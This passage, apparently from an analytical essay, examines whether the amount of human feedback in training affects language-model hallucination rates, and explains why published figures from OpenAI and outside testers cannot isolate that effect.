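Public information about who supplied the feedback is much less precise than these scores. In 2022, OpenAI published the number of prompts that its contractors had answered and ranked for InstructGPT. Its 2025 explanation of the GPT-4o update names the kinds of reward signal but doesn't say how many labels they were based on or how many of those labels came from people. It also says that "humans or existing models" wrote answers, without giving the proportions. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI was using more or less human judgement in 2025 than in 2022.

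The figure of around 1% on LongFact is similarly limited as evidence. It comes from the developer. It also describes a finished family of models, so it could reflect better labels, a fact-checking reward, more knowledge from pretraining, or all of these.

### Why released models can't isolate the effect of human feedback

Outside testers can turn reasoning and search on or off in some deployed models and measure how the hallucination rate changes. Fan and colleagues found an average rate of 58.8% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning or search, 53.8% with reasoning alone, and 38.2% with both. They also compared model sizes, and the rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. Outside testers cannot vary the amount of human feedback in the same way, because changing it means training the model again.

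Factors that testers can vary, such as web search, have effects large enough to hide a substantial effect of human feedback. Suppose a company halves its human labels, which raises the error rate by 5 points, and adds web search in the same release, which lowers it by 16. The error rate falls by 11 points overall, and anyone who knew only about the labels would conclude that cutting them had helped. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the error rate fell by 13 points with reasoning switched off in both, but testers can't tell how much of the drop each of OpenAI's changes caused.

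Reasoning is a further complication because its effect varies between models. It lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate but made no real difference to DeepSeek's models, while the Meta team had earlier found more hallucination in reasoning models. More reasoning doesn't reliably lower the rate either. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting Fan and colleagues tested.

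Models also differ in how willing they are to abstain, and the experiments with abstention rewards showed that training can change this without changing what a model knows. Fan and colleagues' main test doesn't report abstention separately, and AA-Omniscience doesn't show what kind of training produced a model's willingness to abstain.

Publishing label counts would help but wouldn't settle the question. A company may well collect the most human labels for its largest models, which also have the most knowledge and the best tools. Models with more human labels would then be more accurate even if the labels contributed nothing.

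Developers can separate these causes much more easily than outsiders can. OpenAI tests many of its training adjustments independently before combining them into one model, and in April 2025 it had two versions of GPT-4o that differed by a known list of changes. It could have tested the factual accuracy of both versions, and of variants with and without the thumbs signal. That signal was only one kind of human feedback, but the result would have been closer to a controlled measurement than any comparison between companies' products.
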